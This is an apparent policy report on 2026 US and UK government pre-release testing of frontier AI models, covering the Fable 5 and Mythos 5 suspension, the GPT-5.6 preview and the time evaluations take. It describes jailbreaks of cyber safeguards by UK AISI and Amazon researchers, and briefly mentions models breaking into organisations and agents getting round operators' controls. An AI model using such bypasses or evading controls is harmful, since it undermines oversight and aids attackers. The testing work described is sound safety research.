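On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". In the letter, which his office published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with CAISI. He argued that published evaluations helped American developers and researchers, and pointed to CAISI's work on security weaknesses in models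 from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. CAISI examined those models after they were public, so his best example concerned what buyers should know and had little to do with testing before a launch.

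## The Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 releases, June and July 2026

A week after President Trump signed the executive order on frontier models, Anthropic released two new ones. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign users, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Before the end of the month, OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Twice in one month, American officials had changed when the public could use a frontier model, but the evidence suggests that officials outside the testing institutes made those decisions.

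| Date (2026) | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models | |
| 12 June | Commerce issues its order; Anthropic disables both | |
| 26 June | Some US organisations may use Mythos 5 again | OpenAI begins a limited preview |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | |
| 9 July | | OpenAI releases the models publicly |

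### What the institutes tested before 9 June

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are built on the same model. Fable 5, the public version, has filters called classifiers that send requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 runs without the cyber classifiers, and Anthropic offered it only to its Project Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company wanted to release Fable safely "as soon as we could" and accepted classifiers that would block many harmless requests.

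UK AISI ran its cyber tests on early checkpoints of the underlying model, and Anthropic published the findings in the system card. Overall, the model did about as well as Mythos Preview. It took over "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, the same as the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It did not finish "Cooling Tower", the simulated industrial site.

The institute had also built a third network, "Doing Life", with basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine. No model had finished it. Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model, though Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average. The Glasswing partners already had a model this capable, so the results gave Anthropic little reason to withhold Mythos 5 from them.

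The public launch depended much more on the safeguards, which UK AISI had little time to test. Anthropic gave UK AISI the final launch version of Fable's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, the institute's staff had a jailbreak that produced answers to single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, they had extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent, and the model sometimes took several harmful steps in a row. They could not yet make the model complete a long task reliably, but were modifying the jailbreak to try.

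UK AISI described its published findings as "interim results from a compressed testing window", and it was still testing the model when Anthropic released it. Anthropic had written that it expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The findings cover only about the first two days, which is too short to check that expectation. Another week of testing might have shown whether the attack could become a universal jailbreak.

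A public competition also gave Anthropic reason for confidence. Participants made about 100,000 attempts, representing roughly 1,000 hours of effort, to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, and none found a universal jailbreak. They did not attack Fable itself. UK AISI also cautioned against using the speed of its progress to compare the strength of Fable's safeguards with that of other models' safeguards, because it had needed to adapt its methods to longer tasks.

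The American testing is less clearly documented. In the weeks before launch, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic staff attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company does not name the American agency or give its share of the hours. CAISI is the most likely candidate. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have run a test days before the shutdown, but Fable had launched only three days before the shutdown, so the test could have come before or after the launch.

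### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were. Fortune (2026) noted that this included Anthropic employees who were not US citizens. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, which probably explains why the order also applied inside the country.

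Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once, so the company disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. It is hard to see what else the company could have done with no notice. Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Customers could still use Opus 4.8 and other Claude models.

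Read literally, the order also excluded the British testers who were still working on Fable's safeguards. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, an article about a later model, says that UK AISI was still allowed to test Mythos 5 while that model was restricted to selected American organisations. The article does not say whether the institute lost any days of testing.

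The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out, so most of what outsiders know about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix any problems.

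Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Comparing a new model with existing ones is sensible, and the two institutes had also done so in 2024. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the comparison covers only the examples in Amazon's report. The same technique might have got more out of Fable on harder targets.

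UK AISI's jailbreak looks at least as serious as Amazon's. It had produced answers about exploiting flaws and some sequences of harmful actions, and was public in the system card from 9 June. Yet Anthropic's account of the order mentions only Amazon's report. That report apparently led the government to act within three days of launch, even though a similar finding by UK AISI, a government institute, had not stopped the launch.

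Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied as a general rule, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

### How Anthropic's models returned

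The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July, so the public was without it for almost 19 days. Bove (2026) reports two weeks in Fortune, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports roughly three. Both figures are loose roundings of the same period.

On 26 June, after a wait of only 14 days, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, when the controls ended.

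In the meantime, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, and trained a new classifier to block the technique. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops it in more than 99% of cases, but the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic does not give the dates of those tests or say how long the classifier took to build, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 18 days was spent on the repair and how much on negotiation.

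The government and Anthropic negotiated to some extent. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Bove reports. According to the German broadcaster DW, Reuters saw a letter in which Lutnick said he was lifting the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

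Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. When a model "materially" advances abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give selected government partners earlier access to the model and its safeguards. It will also provide computing power for government tests and have its technical staff work alongside the evaluators. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes.

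These commitments could give American testers more time with Anthropic's next models, especially with the safeguards, which UK AISI had received late. But Anthropic did not promise a minimum number of days or agree to wait for a result. It is also unclear how much of a concession the promises were, because the company had already been working with the government on testing for almost two years.

The company also proposed a way to avoid a similar dispute. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria:

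- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how easily someone can turn it into an attack
- how easily someone can find it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. It might score higher on the last, since asking a model to fix some code is an obvious thing to try. The scale alone would not have settled the argument, because the companies and the government would still need to agree on how high a score would justify taking a model offline.

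### OpenAI's limited preview

On 26 June, the day the first American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, OpenAI was starting with "a small group of trusted partners" and would release the models more widely "in the coming weeks".

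The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reports that 20 partners had access to the models through Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI was also supplying them through its API and its coding tool, Codex, so the total may be higher.

It is unclear how much say officials had in choosing these partners. OpenAI says only that it shared their participation with the government, which could mean that it sent officials a list. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a news article, describes the partners as organisations that the government "has approved". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have thought so too. He wrote on X that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. His complaint would make little sense if officials had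 only received a list. They probably had at least an informal veto, though no official document confirms it.

OpenAI said it accepted a short restriction because it believed this was the "strongest path" to a wide release within weeks. It also said it wanted to help the administration work out the voluntary framework under the June executive order, including a process developers could use for later models. OpenAI accepted the restriction before officials had finished the framework, which was due in August.

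A third likely reason, which OpenAI did not give, is that a limited launch was a milder outcome than a forced withdrawal. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw a model already on sale, and that model was still offline when OpenAI made its announcement. Both companies had also confidentially filed for US stock-market listings, which made a public fight with the government even less attractive.

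OpenAI wrote that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI's assessment that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks gives some support to the point about defenders. Altman accepted testing and objected only to the choice of customers.

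According to The Straits Times, US officials also wanted early access to powerful models so that they could identify security threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before companies deployed the models widely. OpenAI's own results give some support to this concern. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get towards turning a software flaw into a working attack, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while using about a third as many output tokens. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release without stronger safeguards.

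In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", the highest level of risk in its safety policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the full release on 9 July, rated all three models "High", the level below, and reported that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The government could reasonably want to check such claims before the public had the model, but officials do not need a say over which companies get it first to do so.

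### Whether GPT-5.6 had an earlier release date

OpenAI did not name an earlier public date in its announcement, but its wording implies that it had a different plan, since a company that already intended to start with a few partners would not need to be asked to. Reuters also described OpenAI as delaying a full public launch. OpenAI most likely meant to offer GPT-5.6 much more widely on or around 26 June, in which case the request delayed the wider release by about 13 days.

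The true delay was longer than that figure if talks with officials had already pushed back the announcement, and shorter if OpenAI would have staged the release anyway. OpenAI gave its own reasons for staging it. The company wrote that tests cannot capture every way of misusing a model, and that it was combining stronger safeguards with "a phased release" because of this uncertainty and the size of the improvement.

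OpenAI says in the preview's system card that it was still testing the safeguards during the preview period. It wanted to find out whether they blocked legitimate work as well as misuse, which is easier to learn from real customers than from staff. OpenAI may therefore have used part of the 13 days for work it would have done anyway, though it could have done much of it after a public launch.

The announcement sets no condition for ending the preview, such as a test result or a fixed number of days, so it is impossible to say what changed between 26 June and 9 July that made officials content with a public release.

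### Who made the decisions

Transformer, which gives the most detailed account available, reports that CAISI was "only peripherally involved" in the decisions to restrict Anthropic's models and in "delaying then approving" GPT-5.6. It attributes the order against Anthropic to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including former AI czar David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, treasury secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick.

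Transformer also cites a Politico list of officials who took part in discussions when the White House first responded to Mythos. The list includes Bessent, Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, three White House staff and Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department. Nobody on the list worked at CAISI. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

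There is some evidence that CAISI mattered more than this suggests. Its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. He also held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the White House's first discussions. CAISI tested both Fable's old safeguards and its new ones. Anthropic built the new ones in response to the order, so CAISI must have tested them after it was issued. If officials wanted the result of that test before lifting the controls, CAISI's timetable would have affected when Fable returned.

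But neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department has said that the return waited for CAISI. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the department's export controls. The evaluation concerned "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion normally means a product reaching someone who is not supposed to have it. The bureau may have relied on CAISI's tests, but Lutnick did not mention them in his statement.

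The order in which the models returned also suggests that the test of the new classifier was not decisive. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, the version without the cyber safeguards, four days before the government cleared Fable, and a better classifier on Fable cannot explain that. Officials seem to have started with users they trusted, which is how export controls usually work.

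Transformer's account of the suspension therefore fits the evidence well. For Fable's return, "peripherally" may understate CAISI's part in the technical work, but it fits the evidence on who made the final decision.

There is less evidence on GPT-5.6. OpenAI says the request for a preview came from "the U.S. government" without naming an agency, and Semafor reported that it came from the White House. OpenAI said that outside testers would continue to attack the safeguards during the preview, so one of the institutes could have been finishing a test in those 13 days. None of the accounts says that officials asked for the preview to give an institute time to finish, or that OpenAI waited for a result before the public launch. The evidence better fits a White House request made for general security reasons.

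UK AISI could not have imposed either delay. It is the only institute whose test was definitely unfinished at one of the launches, and it was still finding weaknesses when Anthropic released Fable on 9 June 2026. The same month, officials with no testing role took a model off the market.

### What the system cards credit to each institute

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has four sections on UK AISI's evaluations, covering the model's cyber abilities, the strength of its cyber safeguards, its alignment, and how well people can monitor it by reading its reasoning. None of the card's headings mentions CAISI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card also has separate sections for UK AISI's evaluations of alignment and monitoring. According to Transformer, both cards list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found.

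Transformer takes this as a sign that UK AISI has been better at testing than CAISI. That may be right, since UK AISI has far more money and staff. But a system card includes only what the developer chose to publish and the tester was willing to release. UK AISI let Anthropic publish its findings in full, including those from an unfinished test. CAISI does some of its testing in classified settings, and it may have reported weaknesses that neither company could describe in public.

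Anthropic also says that an "additional external partner" tested the final version of Fable's cyber safeguards and could not get the model to comply with a single harmful request, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. It does not name the partner, which could be a private firm or a government body. If it was CAISI, the card includes a US government result without crediting the agency. CAISI would also have found no weakness in safeguards that UK AISI got past within hours, though UK AISI developed its own jailbreak, which is a harder test than trying known ones.

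CAISI's only publicly reported view of Fable comes from Anthropic, which wrote that the centre's researchers "agree" that the old and new safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine then reported the phrase as the researchers' own description. CAISI's public reports were on hold, so readers could not check Anthropic's claim against anything from the centre.

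## Who tests first, and which launches waited, August to December 2026

In June 2026 American officials restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI without a published procedure. Agencies finished a procedure by the 1 August deadline in President Trump's executive order, but the White House kept it private. In September it emerged that officials also wanted American testers to see new models before British testers did. Meanwhile, developers held back some models for their own reasons.

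### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework for evaluating new models was finished. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration had not disclosed the document or the testing metrics, or said when companies would start using the framework. The benchmarks and capability thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), but officials decided against publishing it.

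OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the White House framework, according to tportal's Croatian article *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, which draws on Axios. The framework was due to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and non-disclosure agreements. Yet on 4 August, before the White House briefed the industry, Semafor reported that these companies and Meta had not seen the details. The first three had probably seen the draft but not the final text. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, so it may have changed little for companies whose models CAISI was already testing.

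The review applies only to closed models, which the developer keeps under its own control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Models that anyone can download are exempt, probably to keep American companies competitive with Chinese ones. But a developer can't recall a downloadable model after release, so the framework leaves out the launches where testing beforehand would matter most. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained that the framework "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

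It is also unclear when the government's 30 days end. Under the June order, they end when the developer gives the model to its first trusted partners. According to Axios, as relayed by tportal, they end at the public launch. If the framework made that change, government testing and partner access could overlap, and the public would wait less. More likely, this is the same simplification that many reports made in June. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on 9 October 2026, still describes the period as the order does.

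That paper objects mainly to letting the National Security Agency's director both set the threshold for a covered model and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, but acknowledges that this would take time.

A launch can also wait for government approval that involves no testing. On 7 August CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners that get their models early, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary, and CNBC relied on two unnamed people. If they were right, officials now routinely had a say in which customers got new models, which Sam Altman had complained about when OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 in June.

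The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported that nobody had to disclose test results or name the participants. The White House does not appear to have released it by early December. The framework could therefore have delayed a launch by several weeks without the public knowing.

### Why UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1

In September Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the newest version of Anthropic's restricted model. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint. De Zoete added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". That wording doesn't guarantee that the institute will see every important model.

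On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the administration wanted to review the models and secure US systems before partners received them, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment.

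The same office and the White House's science office had asked OpenAI in June to limit the release of GPT-5.6 (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). So the request about Britain came from officials who were already trying to control who received new models.

The official's claim that American testers had always gone first is hard to check, and the policy may be newer than the official implied. UK AISI tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5 before its June launch, and Astra before September. Both tests fit the policy if American testers had already finished with those models, but nobody has published the dates.

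The request also does not fully explain what happened to Mythos 5.1. A rule about the order of testing would only have delayed the institute's access, but according to Anthropic's statement, nobody outside the United States could have the model. If officials had to approve the partner list, they may have left the British institute off it however far the American tests had got. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to NDTV Profit.

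Anthropic had also temporarily halted external cyber evaluations that summer. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. The halt could have reduced UK AISI's testing time if it covered the institute, but there is no public evidence either way. The reported parts of de Zoete's letter give only the restriction to American organisations as the reason for missing Mythos 5.1.

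The administration had a reasonable security argument. A model that finds software flaws is more dangerous while the government's own systems still have those flaws, and every extra copy or user adds some risk. But a British government tester adds much less risk than a long list of companies, and its findings can help the Americans too. In June, UK AISI got past the cyber safeguards on Fable 5 within hours. If such testers go last, the developer has less time to fix what they find.

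### How testing in sequence uses up a schedule

The two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 jointly in 2024. If the American institute has to finish first, the two tests no longer overlap. In the hypothetical schedule below, the access window is 21 days, each institute needs 10 days, and the developer needs 5 days for fixes. Testing in sequence adds 2 days for officials and the developer to clear the model and hand it over.

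| Invented schedule (days) | In parallel | In sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Access window | 21 | 21 |
| American test | 10 | 10 |
| Clearance and handover | 0 | 2 |
| British test | 10, at the same time | 10 |
| Repairs | 5 | 5 |
| Total needed | 15 | 27 |
| Days to spare | 6 | −6 |

Testing takes as long as the slower test if the two institutes work in parallel, but as long as both tests plus the handover if they work in sequence. That is why the schedule in the second column is 6 days short instead of having 6 days to spare, even though neither institute is working more slowly.

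The developer could launch 6 days late, or it could keep its date and give the British institute 4 days instead of 10, which voluntary agreements do not prevent. An American-first rule is therefore more likely to shorten British tests, or push them past the launch, than to delay an American product. The problem grows with the length of the first test. If the US government used a full 30 days, the developer would need 47 days for both tests and the repairs, compared with 35 if the tests ran in parallel.

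The developer could recover some of that time by starting repairs while the British test was running. One advantage of testing in sequence is that the second institute can try to break the repaired version, but only if the first institute shares its findings and the developer has made the repairs by then.

### The access restored in October

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that UK AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", Google's new flagship. He said Britain had worked with the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV Profit, said this reversed a policy that had required White House approval first. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change. Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives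 to talk.

It is less clear what the Americans conceded. Narayan promised access before release, which Britain could have even if it tested second, provided the American tests finished early enough. Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters quoted an American official on the new arrangement. The Indian Express, which carried the Reuters report, noted that ministers had never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely. That may be why Narayan spoke of retaining access rather than regaining it.

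He was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but he did not claim that the arrangement would last. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Neither report mentions a minimum number of days or a published agreement.

### Which of the autumn launches waited

Four launches show how these arrangements worked in practice, though important dates are missing for all of them.

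| Model | Launch | UK AISI's access | US government's access | Did the launch wait for a test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Staged, from 3 September | Before release | OpenAI submitted it for review, according to Altman | No evidence; OpenAI delayed it to improve safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Selected US organisations, by September | None as of de Zoete's letter | Not confirmed | No evidence |
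| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly none before release | Not confirmed | No evidence |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Announced 30 September | Testing by 12 October; start date not public | Not public | No evidence |

Astra is the only one of the four with a known delay, which the White House described as OpenAI's own plan. The rollout began 27 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown in August. That is almost as long as the maximum US window under the June order, so the delay may still have helped the testers. CBS News reported that Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra for review, but this doesn't establish that OpenAI waited for the result.

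UK AISI probably did not have access to Opus 5.5 before launch, but this is unconfirmed, and the evidence is weaker than some headlines suggested. Anthropic released the model on 22 September, the same day OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described the Opus 5.5 release as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI. But he relied on Politico's report, and neither company had replied to him. Mint names only Mythos 5.1 as a model Anthropic withheld.

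After 22 September the institute could presumably use Opus 5.5 like any customer. That would let it attack the public safeguards, but not test the model without them. If the American-first policy applied to Opus 5.5 as the official described, US testers should have had the model before its launch too. None of the reports confirms that they did.

Argon is the model least clearly covered by the request. Politico named OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, although the official spoke of every new frontier model. UK AISI was testing Argon 12 days after Google announced it. Narayan did not give a start date, so the testing could have begun before or after the announcement and does not prove that pre-release access had returned.

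The reports also leave unclear which American body did any testing. The NSA could have reviewed a model under the new framework without involving CAISI's staff.

### CAISSI's budget, leadership and reporting line

CAISI became CAISSI in the autumn. On 12 October The Information reported that three of its senior officials would move to the White House, where, according to CNA, they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier.

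The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November. Its story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two former officials who said that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, though the centre formally remains part of the Commerce Department. Both stories rely on unnamed sources, but they agree on the direction of the change.

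The AP also reported that the centre had no permanent leader. Collin Burns's replacement as director resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also the acting director.

The AP puts CAISSI's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, while Transformer earlier put it at about $15 million. The two outlets may be counting different sources of money. Both accounts imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million, so CAISSI has far less than UK AISI to spend on staff who can start testing a model the day it arrives.

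Moving closer to the White House could give the centre more influence than it reportedly had in June, because a tester who reports to the officials making the decisions is more likely to be heard. Some people told the AP that the move might also bring more money.

CAISSI could become less independent if Cairncross also supervises it. His office has asked one company to limit a launch and two to keep models from British testers, so CAISSI's staff could find it awkward to report that a model he wants to restrict is fairly harmless, or that one the administration wants released is not. Critics quoted in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which carries the full AP story, fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it because the centre has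 stopped publishing its assessments of individual models.

CAISSI still does some public work, although the AP's wording might suggest it has stopped. In October CAISSI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, for handling incidents in which AI agents get round their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. When the administration's new Super Intelligence Force began work that month, it also told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

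CAISSI also continued to help build tests. In late October, Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. The best of roughly 30 frontier models answered about 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, and models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. Having a private test ready saves time during an access window, but people still need to look for new ways past the safeguards.

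### The delays that developers chose

Developers themselves caused the clearest delays of the autumn. News emerged on 28 September that OpenAI had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the Wall Street Journal reported had been planned for October. OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns about the model, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

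OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead by 19 November, when Zvi noted the release in *AI #195*. It is unclear whether this was a repaired GPT-6.1 or a largely new model. If it counts as the replacement, the public waited at most about seven weeks for it.

No account of the decision to halt GPT-6.1 Astra attributes it to an institute's finding. UK AISI may not have had the model, since the halt came four days after Politico reported the request to withhold new models from the institute. American testers could have had the model and raised concerns privately, but the reported reasons, internal tests and worried researchers, are enough to explain the halt.

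Anthropic announced its six-week delay on 30 November, in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Reports disagree about what the company delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that it delayed the public release of its latest model by six weeks. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN story, Anthropic moved the start of early training for its next model from November to January. The second version is almost certainly right. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and KTVU also call it a training delay.

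Amodei described the training delay as proactive and not a response to a security incident. Anthropic is using the time to move well over 100 people towards security, alignment and monitoring, and may extend the delay in January, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The later start will probably delay the model's launch, but outsiders can't tell by how much because Anthropic has not announced a launch date.

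The essay also disclosed a separate pause in the general release of new frontier models, which did delay some launches. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The reports do not say which launches moved or by how many days. Claude Fable 5.2 was out by 19 November, so the pause either began later or did not cover it.

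This is the delay that an institute is most likely to have contributed to. Both institutes had tested Fable's safeguards in June, and UK AISI had found a way past them. But the passage Johnson quotes presents the shortfall as Anthropic's own finding, and none of the coverage mentions either institute's results as a reason for the pause. CAISSI comes up only in Amodei's suggestion that a new law could let it decide when a pause is warranted.

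## How much time testers need, and whether a launch should wait for them

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI delayed models for their own stated reasons. No British or American law required them to give a government tester a set number of days or to wait for the results. There are now proposals to require both, and they are easier to judge if one knows roughly how long a competent test takes.

### What takes the time

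Testers first have to connect the model to their own software, confirm that they have the version they were promised, and check that the company's usage limits allow thousands of runs in a few days. In 2024, a faulty checkpoint of o1 forced the institutes to rework their set-up and run the full tests twice.

The next step is elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability. The AI Security Institute lists several methods, including rewording prompts, adjusting the model's settings, training it further on examples, getting round its refusals, and building software that gives it tools such as internet access. This work is trial and error, with no obvious stopping point. The institute acknowledged that it was far from being able to claim it had found the most a determined user could get out of a model. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability after two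 days of elicitation than after two weeks.

Testers also have to repeat each task, because a model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. If a model succeeds about half the time, the success rate measured over ten attempts has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Forty attempts reduce that to 8, so halving the error takes four times as many attempts.

Deeper access to a model can reduce the number of test runs needed. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting some testers see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word. Testers can then estimate how often the model would give a particular answer while asking the question fewer times.

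Multiple-choice questions are quick to grade, but open-ended ones take much longer. At the AI Security Institute, experts write a marking guide, another model grades the answers, and staff check its marks against those of human experts. Experts also question models directly, which takes so much effort that they usually try each scenario only once.

Human trials are probably the slowest tests, because organisers must recruit participants, design tasks that resemble dangerous work without being dangerous, and wait while people do them. The trials compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. The institute considers it impractical to run such trials for every subject, but uses them to learn which scores on automated tests should cause concern.

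If the developer then fixes something, testers have to check the fix by repeating the attacks that worked and trying new ones, since a filter that blocks one wording may miss another.

### An invented test, with and without more computing power

In an invented example, a tester has 60 tasks, wants 10 attempts at each, and expects each attempt to take 3 hours. That makes 600 attempts and 1,800 hours of running time. The full set takes 72 hours with 25 attempts running at once, or 6 hours with 300. More computing power can't bring it below 3 hours, because a single attempt takes that long.

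Experts then read 120 of the 600 transcripts, spending an hour on each. Four experts who each read for 6 hours a day need 5 days to finish.

| Step (business days) | 25 attempts at once | 300 attempts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up access | 2 | 2 |
| Finding prompts and tools | 4 | 4 |
| Full run | 3 | 1 (6 hours, rounded up) |
| Expert grading | 5 | 5 |
| Quality checks and report | 3 | 3 |
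| Total to first report | 17 | 15 |
| Developer's repairs | 5 | 5 |
| Retest, mostly grading | 3 | 3 |
| Total with repairs | 25 | 23 |

Using twelve times the computing power shortens a 25-day test by 2 days. Four more experts would save 2.5 days on the grading alone, if the tester could find them. Such experts are scarce because they must be able to judge a laboratory protocol or a working cyberattack, and a government must be willing to trust them with the results.

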